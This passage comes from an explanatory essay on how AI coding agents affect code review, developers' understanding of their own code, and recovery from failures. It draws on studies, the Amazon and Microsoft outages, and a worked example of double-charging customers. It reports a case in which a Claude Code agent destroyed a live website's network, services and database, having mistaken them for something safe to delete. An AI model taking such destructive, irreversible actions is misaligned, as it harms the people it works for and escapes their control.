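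None of these experiments planted non-local errors in one model's changes and compared that model's reviews with those of another, equally strong reviewer. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) reports that public data can't fill this gap because the records rarely show which model a product used or which changes were actually wrong. For now, the evidence better supports choosing a strong reviewer and starting a new session than choosing a reviewer just because it comes from a different vendor.

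### Facts outside the repository

Trębacz said in the talk that some context will always be missing, in particular what the developers intended and often the full environment the software runs in. The reviewer has to guess at these. How serious this is for a team depends on where the missing information is.

The shop could easily give the AI reviewer access to the repository that contains the nightly job. The reviewer would then have a fair chance of finding the job, particularly if it were told to search for everything that uses the stored data. Yang and colleagues found that asking agents for more comprehensive findings improved performance by up to 5.8 percent and cost about a tenth more, although the best model gained little. For facts of this kind, the case for a person who already knows the whole system is fairly weak, and it will weaken further as agents improve.

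Other facts aren't in any repository. For example, the payment company may have told the finance team by phone that its records run an hour late on Sundays. Somebody can write this down for the reviewer, and Yang and colleagues recommend giving agents such project knowledge. But only someone who knows about the delay and sees that it matters to the code will think to add it. That person would also have to notice when the payment company fixed the delay, since an agent that relies on a wrong comment in Selenium will probably rely on an outdated note too.

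## Does using AI weaken the understanding that review needs?

The person who warns the AI reviewer that the payment company's records run late on Sundays learned this by working on payments. If agents do most of that work, people will have fewer chances to learn such things. Anthropic's *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (2025) calls a closely related problem the "paradox of supervision". Using Claude well requires supervising it, and supervising it requires coding skills that may fade if people rely on it too much.

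In August 2025 Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. Fifty-five percent used Claude daily to fix errors, and 42 percent used it daily to understand existing code. One engineer said that someone who tracks down a hard bug alone reads a lot of code and documentation unrelated to the bug, and gradually learns how the system fits together. Because Claude goes straight to the problem, the engineer said, much of that reading no longer happens.

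Staff disagreed about how much this matters. One was sure their skills were fading but thought they could get them back if needed. Another worried more about losing the ability to use AI safely than about losing the ability to write code unaided. Some solve a problem by hand now and then to stay sharp. These are the opinions of people whose employer sells the model, and their answers weren't anonymous. They are evidence that engineers take the paradox seriously, but not that anyone has become worse at reviewing code.

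In a later survey, *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), developers rated how often they did or experienced 26 things when programming with and without AI. The biggest drop with AI was in searching documentation and forums. They also reported stepping through code with a debugger and discussing problems with colleagues less often, and losing track more often of what their code was supposed to do. They reported finding and fixing bugs about as much with AI as without it. If they are right, they still fix bugs but do less of the reading and tracing through which they used to learn the system.

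### Learning a new library

The best-known experiment on whether people learn less when AI helps them is *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026). The 52 participants were mostly professional or freelance developers. All had used Python for more than a year, but none had used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes for two small Trio tasks, with written instructions and web search. Half also had a chat assistant, GPT-4o, that could see their code and write the whole solution. The researchers asked everyone to work as fast as possible, then gave them a 14-question quiz to complete without AI.

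People who had used AI averaged 50 percent on the quiz, compared with 67 percent for those who hadn't. The paper also reports a difference of 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points than 17. The gap was about three quarters of a standard deviation. If the scores were normally distributed, roughly 77 percent of the people without AI would have beaten the average person who used it. The AI group finished slightly sooner on average, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

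The gap was widest on questions about debugging and narrowest on questions about reading code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI ran into more errors, a median of three compared with one. Some errors were typing mistakes that taught them nothing, but others forced them to learn how Trio works. For example, a programmer has to put "await" before certain function calls. If it is missing, the function never runs and Python prints a warning. Someone who gets the warning has to find out why, while someone who pastes in a correct solution never sees it. The researchers had not planned to compare question types, so this finding is weaker evidence than the overall result.

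They also watched recordings of the AI users' screens and sorted 24 of them into six patterns:

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors again and again | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
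| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

People who followed the last three patterns averaged about 69 percent, slightly better than the group without AI, while those who followed the first three averaged about 33 percent. In the three patterns that preserved learning, people still worked to understand the code. Those who asked only about concepts hit many errors and solved them on their own. The others had the assistant write code but used its explanations to understand it. Typing out the generated code by hand instead of pasting it did not notably change scores, so the benefit probably came from thinking about the code. The people who kept asking the assistant to fix errors were the slowest and scored the lowest.

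This table doesn't establish that asking questions protects learning. People chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked good questions may have been more curious or more able to begin with. The highest score also comes from only two people. To test the effect, researchers would have to assign people to ask questions.

### Explaining one's own code

A reviewer needs to understand the particular program more than a library. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested whether people understand a program they have just built with AI. They asked 54 computer science students to make a web game like tic-tac-toe, with a five-by-five board and two symbols per turn. Half used a coding agent that edited their files directly. The other half used a chatbot that couldn't see their code and gave only short, general examples, so they had to write or adapt the code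 themselves. Both tools ran on GPT-4.1, and the students didn't know that a test would follow.

The games made by students who used agents met more of the requirements, but these students scored much lower, by more than 0.8 standard deviations, on 12 questions about their own code. Some questions were about which functions the program contained, and others were about what a piece of code was for or how the page would behave if that code changed.

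The students then had 20 minutes to add features, including a new way to win and a reset button. This time everybody had only the chatbot. The former agent users did slightly better, but they had started from better programs. When Balepur and colleagues adjusted for the quality of the starting program, the former agent users did worse. That adjustment is less reliable than a direct comparison, because that quality depended partly on which tool the student had used. The adjusted result does fit the low scores on the questions.

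Students' earlier knowledge of web programming predicted how good the first version of their game would be if they used a chatbot, but not if they used an agent, because nearly all agent users did well. In both groups, earlier knowledge predicted how well students understood their code. Spinellis argued that getting a program to work used to prove that its author understood it, but in this study a working program was not much proof of understanding.

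Agent users who accepted changes one file at a time averaged 78 percent on the questions, compared with 62 percent for those who sent the next request and let the changes go through automatically. The first group had also known more beforehand, yet they still scored below the chatbot users' average. These students got to know a program less well by reading an agent's changes than by writing it. They seemed to realise this, since the agent users rated their own understanding lower than the chatbot users rated theirs, but they still preferred the agent.

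Both groups in that experiment had some AI help. In *More Code, Less Understanding?*, Martin-Lopez, Tufano and colleagues compared working with AI to working without it. Their 69 participants, including 14 professional developers, each did one programming task with any AI tools they liked and another without AI, with up to 75 minutes for each. A language model then wrote questions about the code each participant had produced, and the researchers removed the trivial ones.

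The median participant completed 84 percent of the task with AI and 35 percent without it. The median share of correct answers was 87.5 percent with AI and 100 percent without it. Participants could look at their code while answering, so forgetting what they had written doesn't fully explain the lower share with AI.

*How does AI-assisted coding impact code comprehension?*, in the newsletter Research-Driven Engineering Leadership, summarises the later results. Using AI multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 0.58, after allowing for experience and other differences. Someone who would have answered 90 percent of the questions correctly without AI would get about 84 percent right with it. The loss was statistically clear only for open questions, such as why the participant had chosen a particular approach. It was largest for writing a set of tests from scratch, where AI raised median completeness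 from 42.5 to 100 percent but the median share of correct answers fell from 100 to 67 percent.

Some of the loss may have occurred simply because people using AI had generally finished more of the task. The questions covered whatever a person had produced, so they had more to explain. Professionals showed a loss too, but there were too few of them to be sure. Still, a reviewer most needs an author to answer open questions. If a reviewer asks why the payment retry creates a new reference for each attempt, an author who can only point to the line that does it doesn't help much.

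People also feel less ownership of AI-assisted code. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), students who used ChatGPT considered 45 percent of their submitted code their own, while students who used Google considered 81 percent theirs. Only 2 of the 29 ChatGPT users claimed sole authorship, compared with 13 of the 26 others. A team can still make someone responsible for a change they don't consider their own, but that person may be less inclined to defend or maintain it.

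Burelli and colleagues (2026) recorded students' brain activity and blinking as they programmed. When students used AI, one measure of brain activity was lower during the first task, and they blinked more during the second. Both results are consistent with less mental effort, but neither measures how well the students understood the code.

### Finding errors in one's own code

The experiment most like code review asked people to find errors. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, tested 35 students, academics and professional developers on three short Java programming tasks. Each participant solved one task by hand and one with a chat model, and only read the description of the third. The researchers then planted errors, such as a plus changed to a minus or a reversed condition, in the participant's two solutions and in a ready-made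 solution to the third task.

| Code with planted errors | Errors found | Average time spent searching |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Written by hand | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s |
| Produced with AI | 80.0% | 2 min 33 s |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s |

People missed 20 percent of the errors in code they had produced with AI and 11.5 percent in code they had written by hand. Oertel and colleagues ran their statistical test on search time per error found, where the difference between hand-written and AI-assisted code was only just significant (p = 0.043). AI users did much better than people who had never seen the code, so people do learn something about code by asking for it and fitting it together.

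AI cut the average programming time from nearly 25 minutes to about 14 and a half, and added only half a minute to the search for errors. Participants could have spent some of the saved time studying the code, but the screen recordings show no obvious increase in testing or other checks. Ten participants admitted to checking the generated code only superficially, including one who said, "tests pass, zap, done. That's a problem for my future self."

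Memory may explain most of the difference in errors found. Participants said they had spotted 59 percent of the errors they found in hand-written code because they remembered the original. For AI-assisted code, the figure was 34 percent. If each kind of code had contained 100 errors, the averages would work out roughly like this:

| | Written by hand | Produced with AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Found by remembering the original | 52 | 27 |
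| Not found that way | 48 | 73 |
| Found some other way | 36 | 53 |
| Share of those not remembered that people still found | about three quarters | about three quarters |

So when memory didn't help, people were about equally good at finding errors in both kinds of code. This is a rough estimate because it relies on participants' accounts of their own thinking, and the errors they remembered may also have been the easiest ones. It matters for review because the researchers had put errors into correct code, so anyone who remembered the correct version had an advantage. When a model makes the error, there is no correct version to remember. The experiment is good evidence that people know AI-assisted code less well, but weaker evidence that they would miss more of a model's own mistakes.

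People who copied more of the task description into their requests took longer to find each error, as did those who kept more of the generated code. The chat model was Qwen3-32B, which was small enough for the researchers to run themselves. A stronger model might leave people with even less to do, or it might write code that is closer to what they expect and so easier to follow.

### Working on existing code

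Professional developers spend much of their time changing existing programs, and the evidence that AI reduces understanding is weaker for this kind of work. Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025) gave 15 graduate students a sports website with 3,818 lines of code. The students added one feature without AI and then another with GitHub Copilot. They passed an average of 7.2 of the 13 tests with Copilot and 4.2 without it.

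After each round, the students answered questions about the website much like those a reviewer has to answer, such as which files someone would have to edit for a new feature or what would happen if a block of code were missing. They averaged 52 percent without Copilot and 48 percent with it, a difference that could easily be chance. But everybody used Copilot in the second round, when half an hour of earlier work on the same website should have raised their scores. It is a little discouraging that it did not. With only 15 people, though, the experiment could have missed a moderate loss or gain.

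Qiao and colleagues also compared the half of the students who understood the website better with the other half. After writing some code, the better half went back to look at it about 11 times on average, and the others about twice. The better half spent 8 percent of their time reading Copilot's responses, compared with 24 percent for the others. As with the six patterns, nobody can tell from this whether going back to the code produced the understanding or stronger students simply had better habits.

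Oertel and colleagues describe another small experiment, in which Alakmeh and colleagues found no major difference in understanding between 21 people working with and without AI. Participants who let AI lead the work did well while they had the AI, but struggled to understand the code and apply what they had learned to other tasks.

### From an hour in the laboratory to years at work

All these experiments test whether people learn less about something new when AI helps them. The paradox of supervision also concerns whether experienced people lose skills they already have. A senior engineer at Anthropic said they mainly used AI when they already knew what the answer should look like, a judgement they had developed by doing things "the hard way". None of these experiments followed such an engineer for two years to see whether that judgement lasted.

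The participants also took their tests almost immediately, when those who had written code by hand still remembered it clearly. After a month, this group might have forgotten so much that the difference disappeared. The people who had used AI might equally have forgotten more, because they had less understanding to help them remember.

Quizzes can exaggerate the practical effect of weaker understanding. Balepur and colleagues showed students only short extracts of their code in the questions, whereas a reviewer can open any file. A developer who forgets a function's name can look it up in seconds. Looking up why the function exists is harder, and participants in the study by Martin-Lopez and colleagues did worse on that kind of question with AI, even though they had the code in front of them.

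None of the experiments asked people to review an agent's change to a system they had worked on for months. Oertel and colleagues planted their errors inside short methods, so people could find them without knowing about code elsewhere, such as a nightly job in another repository. Most of the tools were also chat assistants that are now old. Judy Hanwen Shen and Tamkin expect coding agents to reduce learning more than chat assistants do, because people do even less of the work themselves. The web game experiment fits that prediction, but it is the only one of these experiments that compared an agent with a chatbot.

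### Using AI to learn a system faster

The same tools can also help people learn. A newcomer to the shop can ask an agent what uses the list of timed-out payments, get an answer with the relevant lines of code, and immediately ask a follow-up question. Without the agent, they might have waited a day for a busy colleague or not asked at all. At Anthropic, one employee reported asking many more questions than before, 80 to 90 percent of them to Claude. Others said they had learned faster and taken on kinds of programming that used to scare them.

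Learning less from each task might not matter if people complete more tasks. Suppose a developer learns three quarters as much from each task with AI but completes twice as many:

0.75 × 2 = 1.5

That developer would learn 50% more, provided the extra tasks taught them something new. Experiments have produced mixed results on whether AI doubles the work completed. Participants in Martin-Lopez and colleagues' experiment completed more than twice as much of their tasks with AI, but those in Judy Hanwen Shen and Tamkin's were not significantly faster. If the developer hands over all the extra tasks and barely reads the code, the three-quarters figure would be far too high.

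Much may depend on whether people expect to need the knowledge. In these experiments they had little reason to study the code, and in the Trio experiment the instructions told them to hurry. Oertel and colleagues cite work by Grinschgl and colleagues in which people who let a tool remember things for them did worse on a surprise memory test, but the loss almost vanished when they knew about the test in advance. Those experiments didn't involve programming, but if the result carries over, a team could prevent much of the loss by routinely asking authors to explain their changes without help, as several open-source projects already require.

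When people can choose how to use AI, many choose the easier way. Half of the 24 AI users in the table of patterns used the assistant in one of the three ways associated with low scores. In the experiment by Qiao and colleagues, ten of the 15 students said Copilot had not helped them understand the website, and one said they had used it to search the code rather than to explain it.

An agent also can't provide information that nobody has written down. A senior engineer at Anthropic was sad that junior colleagues came to them with fewer questions, but accepted that those colleagues now got better answers and learned faster. For questions about the code, this is probably a good trade. But a junior developer who asks the finance team about timeouts may also hear about the delay on Sundays, which the developer wouldn't have known to ask about.

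### What expertise still adds

The loss of some skills may not matter much if people need less skill to direct an agent. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines this using about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. In a typical session, people made about 70 percent of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made about 80 percent of the decisions about how to do it.

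A model rated the user's expertise in the task for each session and judged whether the user had achieved their goal. A "verified success" also required firm evidence, such as passing tests, saved work or the user's confirmation. Users rated as novices reached verified success in 15 percent of sessions, and those rated intermediate or higher did so in 28 to 33 percent. In sessions that ran into trouble, the figures were 4 percent for novices and 15 percent for experts. Novices gave up on 19 percent of the troubled sessions without having produced any code, compared with 5 to 7 percent for everyone else. The comparisons account for differences in the type and estimated value of the work.

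Expertise here means knowing the subject, not necessarily how to program. An accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert if they can tell Claude exactly which rules a bookkeeping program must follow and notice when it gets an unusual case wrong. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent for people in other jobs. Somebody from the shop's finance team might therefore direct an agent's work on payments better than a programmer who knows nothing about them.

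This weakens the paradox somewhat. Part of the knowledge a supervisor needs is about the software's subject, such as payments or accounts, and people can keep learning that without writing code. Most of the benefit also came from moving from novice to intermediate, which suggests that a working knowledge of the subject is usually enough to complete a task.

However, a user can complete a task without catching the errors in it. The agent's payment retry passed its tests and would probably count as a verified success, even though it charges 200 customers twice a day. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't see what happened to the code afterwards. The expertise ratings are also partly circular, because one sign of expertise was that the user corrected Claude more than Claude corrected the user. A session that went badly could therefore make its user look less expert.

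### What a longer trial would have to measure

A better trial would follow developers at work for at least six months. It would need to include experienced engineers as well as juniors, because only people who have a skill can lose it. The researchers could randomly assign participants to different ways of working. One group might use agents however it liked, another might have to explain every change without help before merging it, and a third might write some of its code by hand.

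The study should mainly measure how well people review code. At the start and every couple of months after that, participants would review changes to their own company's software, some with planted errors, including non-local ones. The researchers would record how many errors each person caught, how many correct changes they rejected, and how long they took. Participants should do some reviews alone and some with an AI reviewer, since the AI might make up for what people had forgotten. A few reviews should cover parts of the system that the participant had not touched for weeks, to test what they remember.

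To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference as large as the one between 88.5 and 80 percent of errors found, the trial would need about 28 people per group, each looking for ten errors, or 280 attempts per group. It would actually need somewhat more people because one person's results tend to be similar, and more still if the true difference were smaller.

Keeping participants from using AI would be harder in a six-month study. In the first pilot for the Trio experiment, 35 percent of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. Shen and Tamkin gave explicit warnings in the second pilot, and about a quarter still used it. Developers who have used agents every day for a year would probably find it even harder to give them up for six months, so comparing different ways of using AI may be more realistic than looking for a group that never uses it.

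## Does recovery from failure depend on understanding?

People and AI reviewers both miss many errors, even when looking at the faulty code, so some errors will reach customers however carefully a team reviews. Recovery means stopping the harm from such an error, repairing its effects and preventing its return. People who favour end-to-end understanding expect it to matter a great deal for recovery, because a team has too little time to learn the system while it is failing. Sceptics can reply that a team often simply restores the previous version, which takes minutes and requires little understanding.

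### Six steps, and what a rollback covers

Engineers call putting back the previous version a rollback. Many teams also use feature flags, switches that turn off a piece of new code without installing anything. Both are fast, but they cover only part of recovery:

| Step | What the team has to do | Does a rollback do it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Notice | Learn that something is wrong | No |
| Contain | Stop further harm | Usually, if the team undoes the right change |
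| Diagnose | Find the cause | Partly, because the cause was probably in that change if the harm stops |
| Repair the code | Make the software do what it should | It removes the error, but also the feature |
| Repair the data | Correct records, return money, restore deleted files | No |
| Prevent a return | Make sure nobody introduces the error again | No |

A team that can roll back a change will often contain a failure before looking for its cause. But a rollback can cause new problems. For example, if the new version has been saving data in a new format, the old version may not be able to read it.

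### Repairing the double charges

Suppose the payment retry has been running for ten days when a customer complains about paying twice. At 200 a day, the retry itself has made 2,000 customers pay twice by then. The nightly job has also charged some customers again after a successful retry. If that happens 100 times a day and the average order is €40, the shop owes a lot of money:

(200 + 100) × 10 days = 3,000 customers

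3,000 × €40 = €120,000

A developer rolls back the change at noon. The checkout program stops retrying, but about 50 more customers will pay twice that night because the morning's timed-out attempts are still on the nightly job's list. Pausing the job would protect them, but it would also stop the shop from collecting money for unpaid orders. Removing only the attempts whose orders a retry has already paid would be better. A developer who doesn't know about the job won't know that the list needs correcting before midnight.

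The rollback has also refunded nobody. For each order, the shop needs to work out:

refund due = money taken for the order − price of the order − refunds already made

The first figure has to come from the payment company's records, which list charges by reference, so someone must match the references to orders. The checkout program stores references for its own attempts, and the finance team's job stores references for the charges it makes. A developer who knows only the checkout program would find 2,000 of the customers and miss the other 1,000, with no sign that the list was incomplete.

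The developer could instead search the payment company's records for two equal charges to the same card within a day. That would probably find most of both groups, but the developer would also end up refunding customers who had placed two identical orders on purpose. Some customers may also get their money back twice if a refund request times out and the refund program sends it again.

Rolling back also brings back the failed checkouts that the product manager complained about. Someone will eventually ask for a fix again, and a new agent session with no record of the incident may well write the same retry. In this example, a rollback contains most of the damage and requires little understanding. Repairing the data requires knowing where the records are, though an agent with access to all of them could probably match them faster than a person.

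*An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes a case in which the main problem was lost data. Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code to update a website. Because of a small setup mistake on a new laptop, the agent mistook the live site for something it could safely delete, and destroyed its network, services and a database holding years of course data. Grigorev eventually restored the data with help from Amazon Web Services support staff. Understanding the website's code would not have brought the database back. Grigorev blamed the loss on letting the agent both plan and carry out the changes, which had removed the checks that should have prevented it.

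### Two accounts of Amazon's outages

In March 2026 the Financial Times linked a series of failures at Amazon to AI tools, and Amazon disputed much of the story. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) summarises the newspaper's account. Amazon's shopping website had four serious incidents in one week, including one that kept customers from the checkout, their account details and product prices for six hours. A document prepared for a meeting about the outages listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents since the third quarter of 2025. Somebody deleted that reference before the meeting, but the newspaper saw both versions. CNBC reported that Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible, had written that safeguards for generative AI were not fully established. Treadwell also promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical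 parts of the shop.

Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon calls this a user error and blames its own systems for letting the error spread further than it should have. It also says that the incidents were unrelated, the meeting was a routine weekly one, AWS was not involved, and it did not introduce new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools.

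The accounts conflict less than they seem to. A change an engineer makes on an AI tool's advice is AI-assisted, even if a person wrote every line. Adding friction to critical changes also doesn't necessarily mean requiring people who use AI to get approval. But the deleted line concerned a pattern over several months, so Amazon's statement about one week's incidents doesn't settle whether that pattern existed.

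Amazon's own version gives some support to the case for understanding, since an engineer who knew the system well might have recognised that the advice was out of date. But this is evidence about how a failure started, and neither account explains how engineers ended the outages or whether knowing the system helped them do so faster.

An earlier dispute concerns an AWS outage in December 2025. Nolan cites a Financial Times report that it followed changes engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, to make. Amazon attributes the outage to a misconfigured role (a set of permissions) and says the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. The outage affected one service, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and no customer contacted Amazon about it. Amazon also denies the newspaper's claim that a second event affected AWS.

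Both explanations could be true, because Kiro may have made the change and the permissions may have allowed it. Amazon responded in part by requiring peer review for access to live systems. A rule like this limits what an agent can damage, even if nobody has read the agent's code.

### Microsoft's fifteen hours

A much larger failure on 12 and 13 November 2026 apparently had nothing to do with AI. Microsoft's email and many of its other services stopped working for most of a day. According to Reuters' *Microsoft Declares 'Code Red' After Historic Outage, Internal Memos Show* (2026), the outage affected governments from Australia to the United States, delayed trading firms and disrupted airline communications. Windows Central's *Microsoft apologizes for outage affecting Outlook, Teams, and Microsoft 365* quotes a post in which Microsoft called the outage a technical issue "not related to cyber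 or AI / agents".

The Microsoft 365 outage began with a Windows fix that Microsoft installed in July on its gateway servers, which connect people to their email. Under heavy load, the fix made processes on a server wait for one another until the server stopped responding. Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*, explains that Microsoft had tested the fix mainly on weaker machines, where the problem was milder. The fix then ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble.

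In its final report, Microsoft (2026) names three conditions that set off the defect. Maintenance had reduced the number of working servers, traffic from the chat program Teams had moved to the email gateways, and North American use was at its peak. Microsoft says its systems would normally have handled all three at once. When servers failed, the service automatically sent their traffic to healthy ones, which then failed too. More than 80 percent of the servers were unresponsive within two hours.

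Servers had been failing sporadically for about 15 hours before the main alert. The Straits Times' *Microsoft bug undetected since July triggered worldwide outage* (2026) reports that Microsoft had little idea during that time that a bigger problem was coming. The next table combines times from Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* (2026), Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) and 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*.

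| Time since the main alert | Progress |
| --- | --- |
| 3 hours | Engineers have worked out that failed servers, not extra traffic, are overloading the rest |
| 5 hours 40 minutes | Restarts and other attempted fixes have not worked |
| 15 hours | Engineers start installing an update that undoes the July change |
| 22 hours | Email on the web works normally worldwide |
| 23 hours 50 minutes | The disruption ends |

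Rolling back recent updates had no effect because the faulty change was older. The update that finally worked was also a kind of rollback, because it returned the code to its earlier state. A rollback is quick only when a team knows what to undo, and Microsoft needed 15 hours to find the cause, write the update and begin installing it.

The remaining nine hours were due more to load than to diagnosis. Waiting traffic overwhelmed servers as soon as they restarted, so engineers brought the servers back in batches. Microsoft also gave incoming messages extra time to arrive, which kept them from bouncing. Office Watch reports that no email was lost, but warns that some messages sent from phones may have failed.

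*Microsoft Declares "Code Red" After Disastrous Outage* (Landymore, 2026) describes internal memos that Reuters obtained. Amanda Silver, a Microsoft vice president, compared the response to a "fog of war". Engineers exchanged more than 11,000 messages in 11 chats while the data they needed was spread across several tracking systems. This fits the view that recovery is slow when nobody can see how the parts of a system affect one another. But it doesn't show that someone with end-to-end understanding would have found the July change sooner. Putting all the data on one screen might have helped just as much. The outage does show that a company can lose its understanding of its whole system without AI being the cause.

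### Is agents' code harder to build on?

Once the harm has stopped, somebody has to change the code, and this will take longer if agents write code that is hard to work with. Two recent experiments tested whether agents write such code by having other agents make the later changes.

Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, started with 1,377 tasks from real projects. They deleted the contents of the relevant functions, had an agent write them again, and kept the agent's version only if it passed the tests for the original behaviour. They then asked an agent to make the next change, starting from either that version or the human one. In 12 of 16 combinations of model and task collection, agents solved fewer tasks when they built on agents' code than when they built on human code, with a largest drop of 13.1 percentage points.

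The usual measures of messy code mostly failed to explain the gap. The best predictors were small differences in how the code checked its input and handled errors. Some of the gap may come from the study's design, because the projects' developers wrote the later tests with their own code in mind. The models, which included GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, are also old.

Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, used 100 sequences of three changes each from 50 Python projects. Agents attempted each later change twice, once on top of the developers' earlier changes and once on top of their own. Their success rate was 5.6 percentage points lower when they built on their own code. The gap grew to 14.0 points when the tests for earlier changes also had to pass.

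Most of this disadvantage came from errors already in the code. Two thirds of the agent-built starting points already failed an earlier test, and only 1.9 percent of attempts from those starting points ended with every test passing. When the agent's earlier work passed all its tests and had not already solved the next task, the disadvantage disappeared, and agents did 2.7 points better on their own code, though that difference could be chance.

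The experiments seem to disagree about code that passes its tests, since Patel and colleagues still found a disadvantage with such code. This may be because their tests missed small differences in behaviour, while Pan and colleagues tied every test to a stated requirement. The projects in the second experiment were also small, with a median of 1,744 lines. Both results suggest that code that behaves slightly wrongly hinders later agents more than code that looks untidy.

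Neither experiment tested people. An agent can read thousands of lines of oddly organised code in seconds, whereas a person may need an afternoon. But a person who remembers what the code was for may notice an old error that the next agent copies.

Sawada, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?*, followed 508 files created by agents and 508 created by people for at least six months each. Dividing their totals gives about 0.36 bug fixes per agent-created file and 0.56 per human-created file. Sawada and colleagues warn that the lower rate for agents may not mean their code is better, because developers may be avoiding code they find hard to understand, or some of the files may hardly be used.

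People made 83 percent of the later changes to the agent-created files. The researchers counted a change as an agent's only if it came from the agent's own account, so changes a developer made with an agent under their own name would count as a person's. The figure shows that people remain involved in most of this maintenance, but not how much of it they did unaided.

Studies of how long agents' code lasts before someone changes it have reached conflicting results. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) show in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* that much of the conflict comes from how researchers measure survival. They analysed the same 854,139 lines in 88 ways, varying, for example, whether they counted lines or pull requests and whether renaming a variable counted as a change.

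For Devin, an agent that works with little supervision, the result depended on how uncertainty was calculated. When every line was treated as independent, 15 of 22 analyses across projects found that people or agents changed Devin's code sooner than human code. Only 3 did when the calculation allowed for lines in the same project changing together. If a developer reorganises a folder and changes 900 lines in one afternoon, that is closer to one event than to 900. Code from more closely supervised agents, mostly Copilot, tended to last longer than human code under nearly all the analytical choices.

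The studies also differ on who does the maintenance. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab report that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found most follow-up fixes came from the agent that had written the code. In the Rahman team's own data, people made most of the changes by every measure the team used. The results may differ partly because Takerngsaksiri's team counted fixes, while Rahman's counted every kind of change.

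None of these measures is quite right for judging recovery. A line of code may last because it is correct, because nobody uses it, or because everyone is afraid to change it. A survey that Nolan cites comes closer to measuring how hard repairs are for people. Nearly 30 percent of senior engineers said that correcting AI output used up most of the time it had saved them, compared with 17 percent of junior engineers. Fastly, which sells services for running websites, conducted the survey in July 2025, and the answers are people's own estimates. Senior engineers may also get harder repairs or notice more errors.

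### Letting agents repair the failure

If agents can find and repair failures themselves, a team may not need people who already know the system. This is attractive in a case like Microsoft's outage, where much of the engineers' difficulty was in gathering information from many places. An agent with access to every tracking system could search them all at once, and it could start at any hour without waiting for the one person who remembers the July fix.

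Castro (2026) reports in *Microsoft declared a "code red." Here's what that actually means* that Microsoft wants to resolve future worldwide incidents within an hour. According to Landymore, the company plans to use more AI agents to help engineers diagnose problems and sort through data. The plan doesn't yet show how much time agents would save.

Agents can already repair code. Starting from human-written code, the four models that Patel and colleagues tested solved between 63 and 75 percent of the tasks in a well-known collection of bug reports, and 39 to 46 percent in a harder collection with longer changes across several files. Newer models would probably do better. But each task began with a written description of what was wrong, so somebody had already noticed the problem. In the payment example, the shop took ten days to notice it.

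An agent working on another task may not notice an existing error. The agents that Pan and colleagues tested rarely fixed the failures they inherited. This is a weak test of their ability, because nobody had asked them to look for old errors and they never saw the failing tests. But it suggests that a team can't count on agents to fix old mistakes while doing other work.

Acting quickly on a wrong diagnosis can make a failure worse. Microsoft's automatic systems moved traffic away from failing servers, which is normally the right response, but this spread the failure to healthy ones. An agent or a person who saw only the failing servers might do the same. Microsoft's engineers also spent hours on restarts that didn't last. If the shop's agent can read the payment company's records but not issue refunds, it can prepare the list of 3,000 customers, and a mistake in the list will do no harm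 until somebody approves it.

The list is still hard to check. If the agent has never seen the finance team's job, it will produce a list of 2,000 names that looks complete but omits another 1,000. The person approving it needs to know enough to ask about the missing names, or to ask the finance team whether anyone else charges cards.

### What would show that understanding shortens recovery

Companies already have some of the evidence in their incident records, which usually show who responded and when. Researchers could compare incidents where the engineer on duty had recently worked on the failing part with similar incidents where the engineer hadn't. The rota is set weeks earlier, so who is on duty doesn't depend on how severe the failure is. Comparing experts with newcomers in general would be misleading, because teams call in their experts for the worst failures. Even the on-duty comparison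 would probably understate the value of knowing the system, because the engineer can always call a colleague for help.

Drills would allow a cleaner test. Researchers could plant faults in a copy of a real system, then assign them at random to engineers who know it and to equally skilled engineers who don't. Recovery times vary enormously, so it is easier to compare how many times they double than to compare minutes. Suppose the standard deviation is one and a half doublings and knowing the system halves the time, a difference of one doubling. A common rule of thumb for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference gives:

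drills per group ≈ 16 × (1.5 ÷ 1)² = 36

Half the engineers in each group should have an AI agent with access to the code, logs and data. If newcomers with agents recover as quickly and completely as engineers who know the system, then fast recovery doesn't depend on knowing the system beforehand. If they fall behind only when the fault involves something no agent can look up, teams would know which knowledge engineers should remember or write down.

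The researchers would have to time each step separately and check whether the repair was complete as well as how fast it was. A shop that rolled back the retry within five minutes of the first complaint would have an excellent recovery time, even if it never refunded the 1,000 customers the nightly job had charged.
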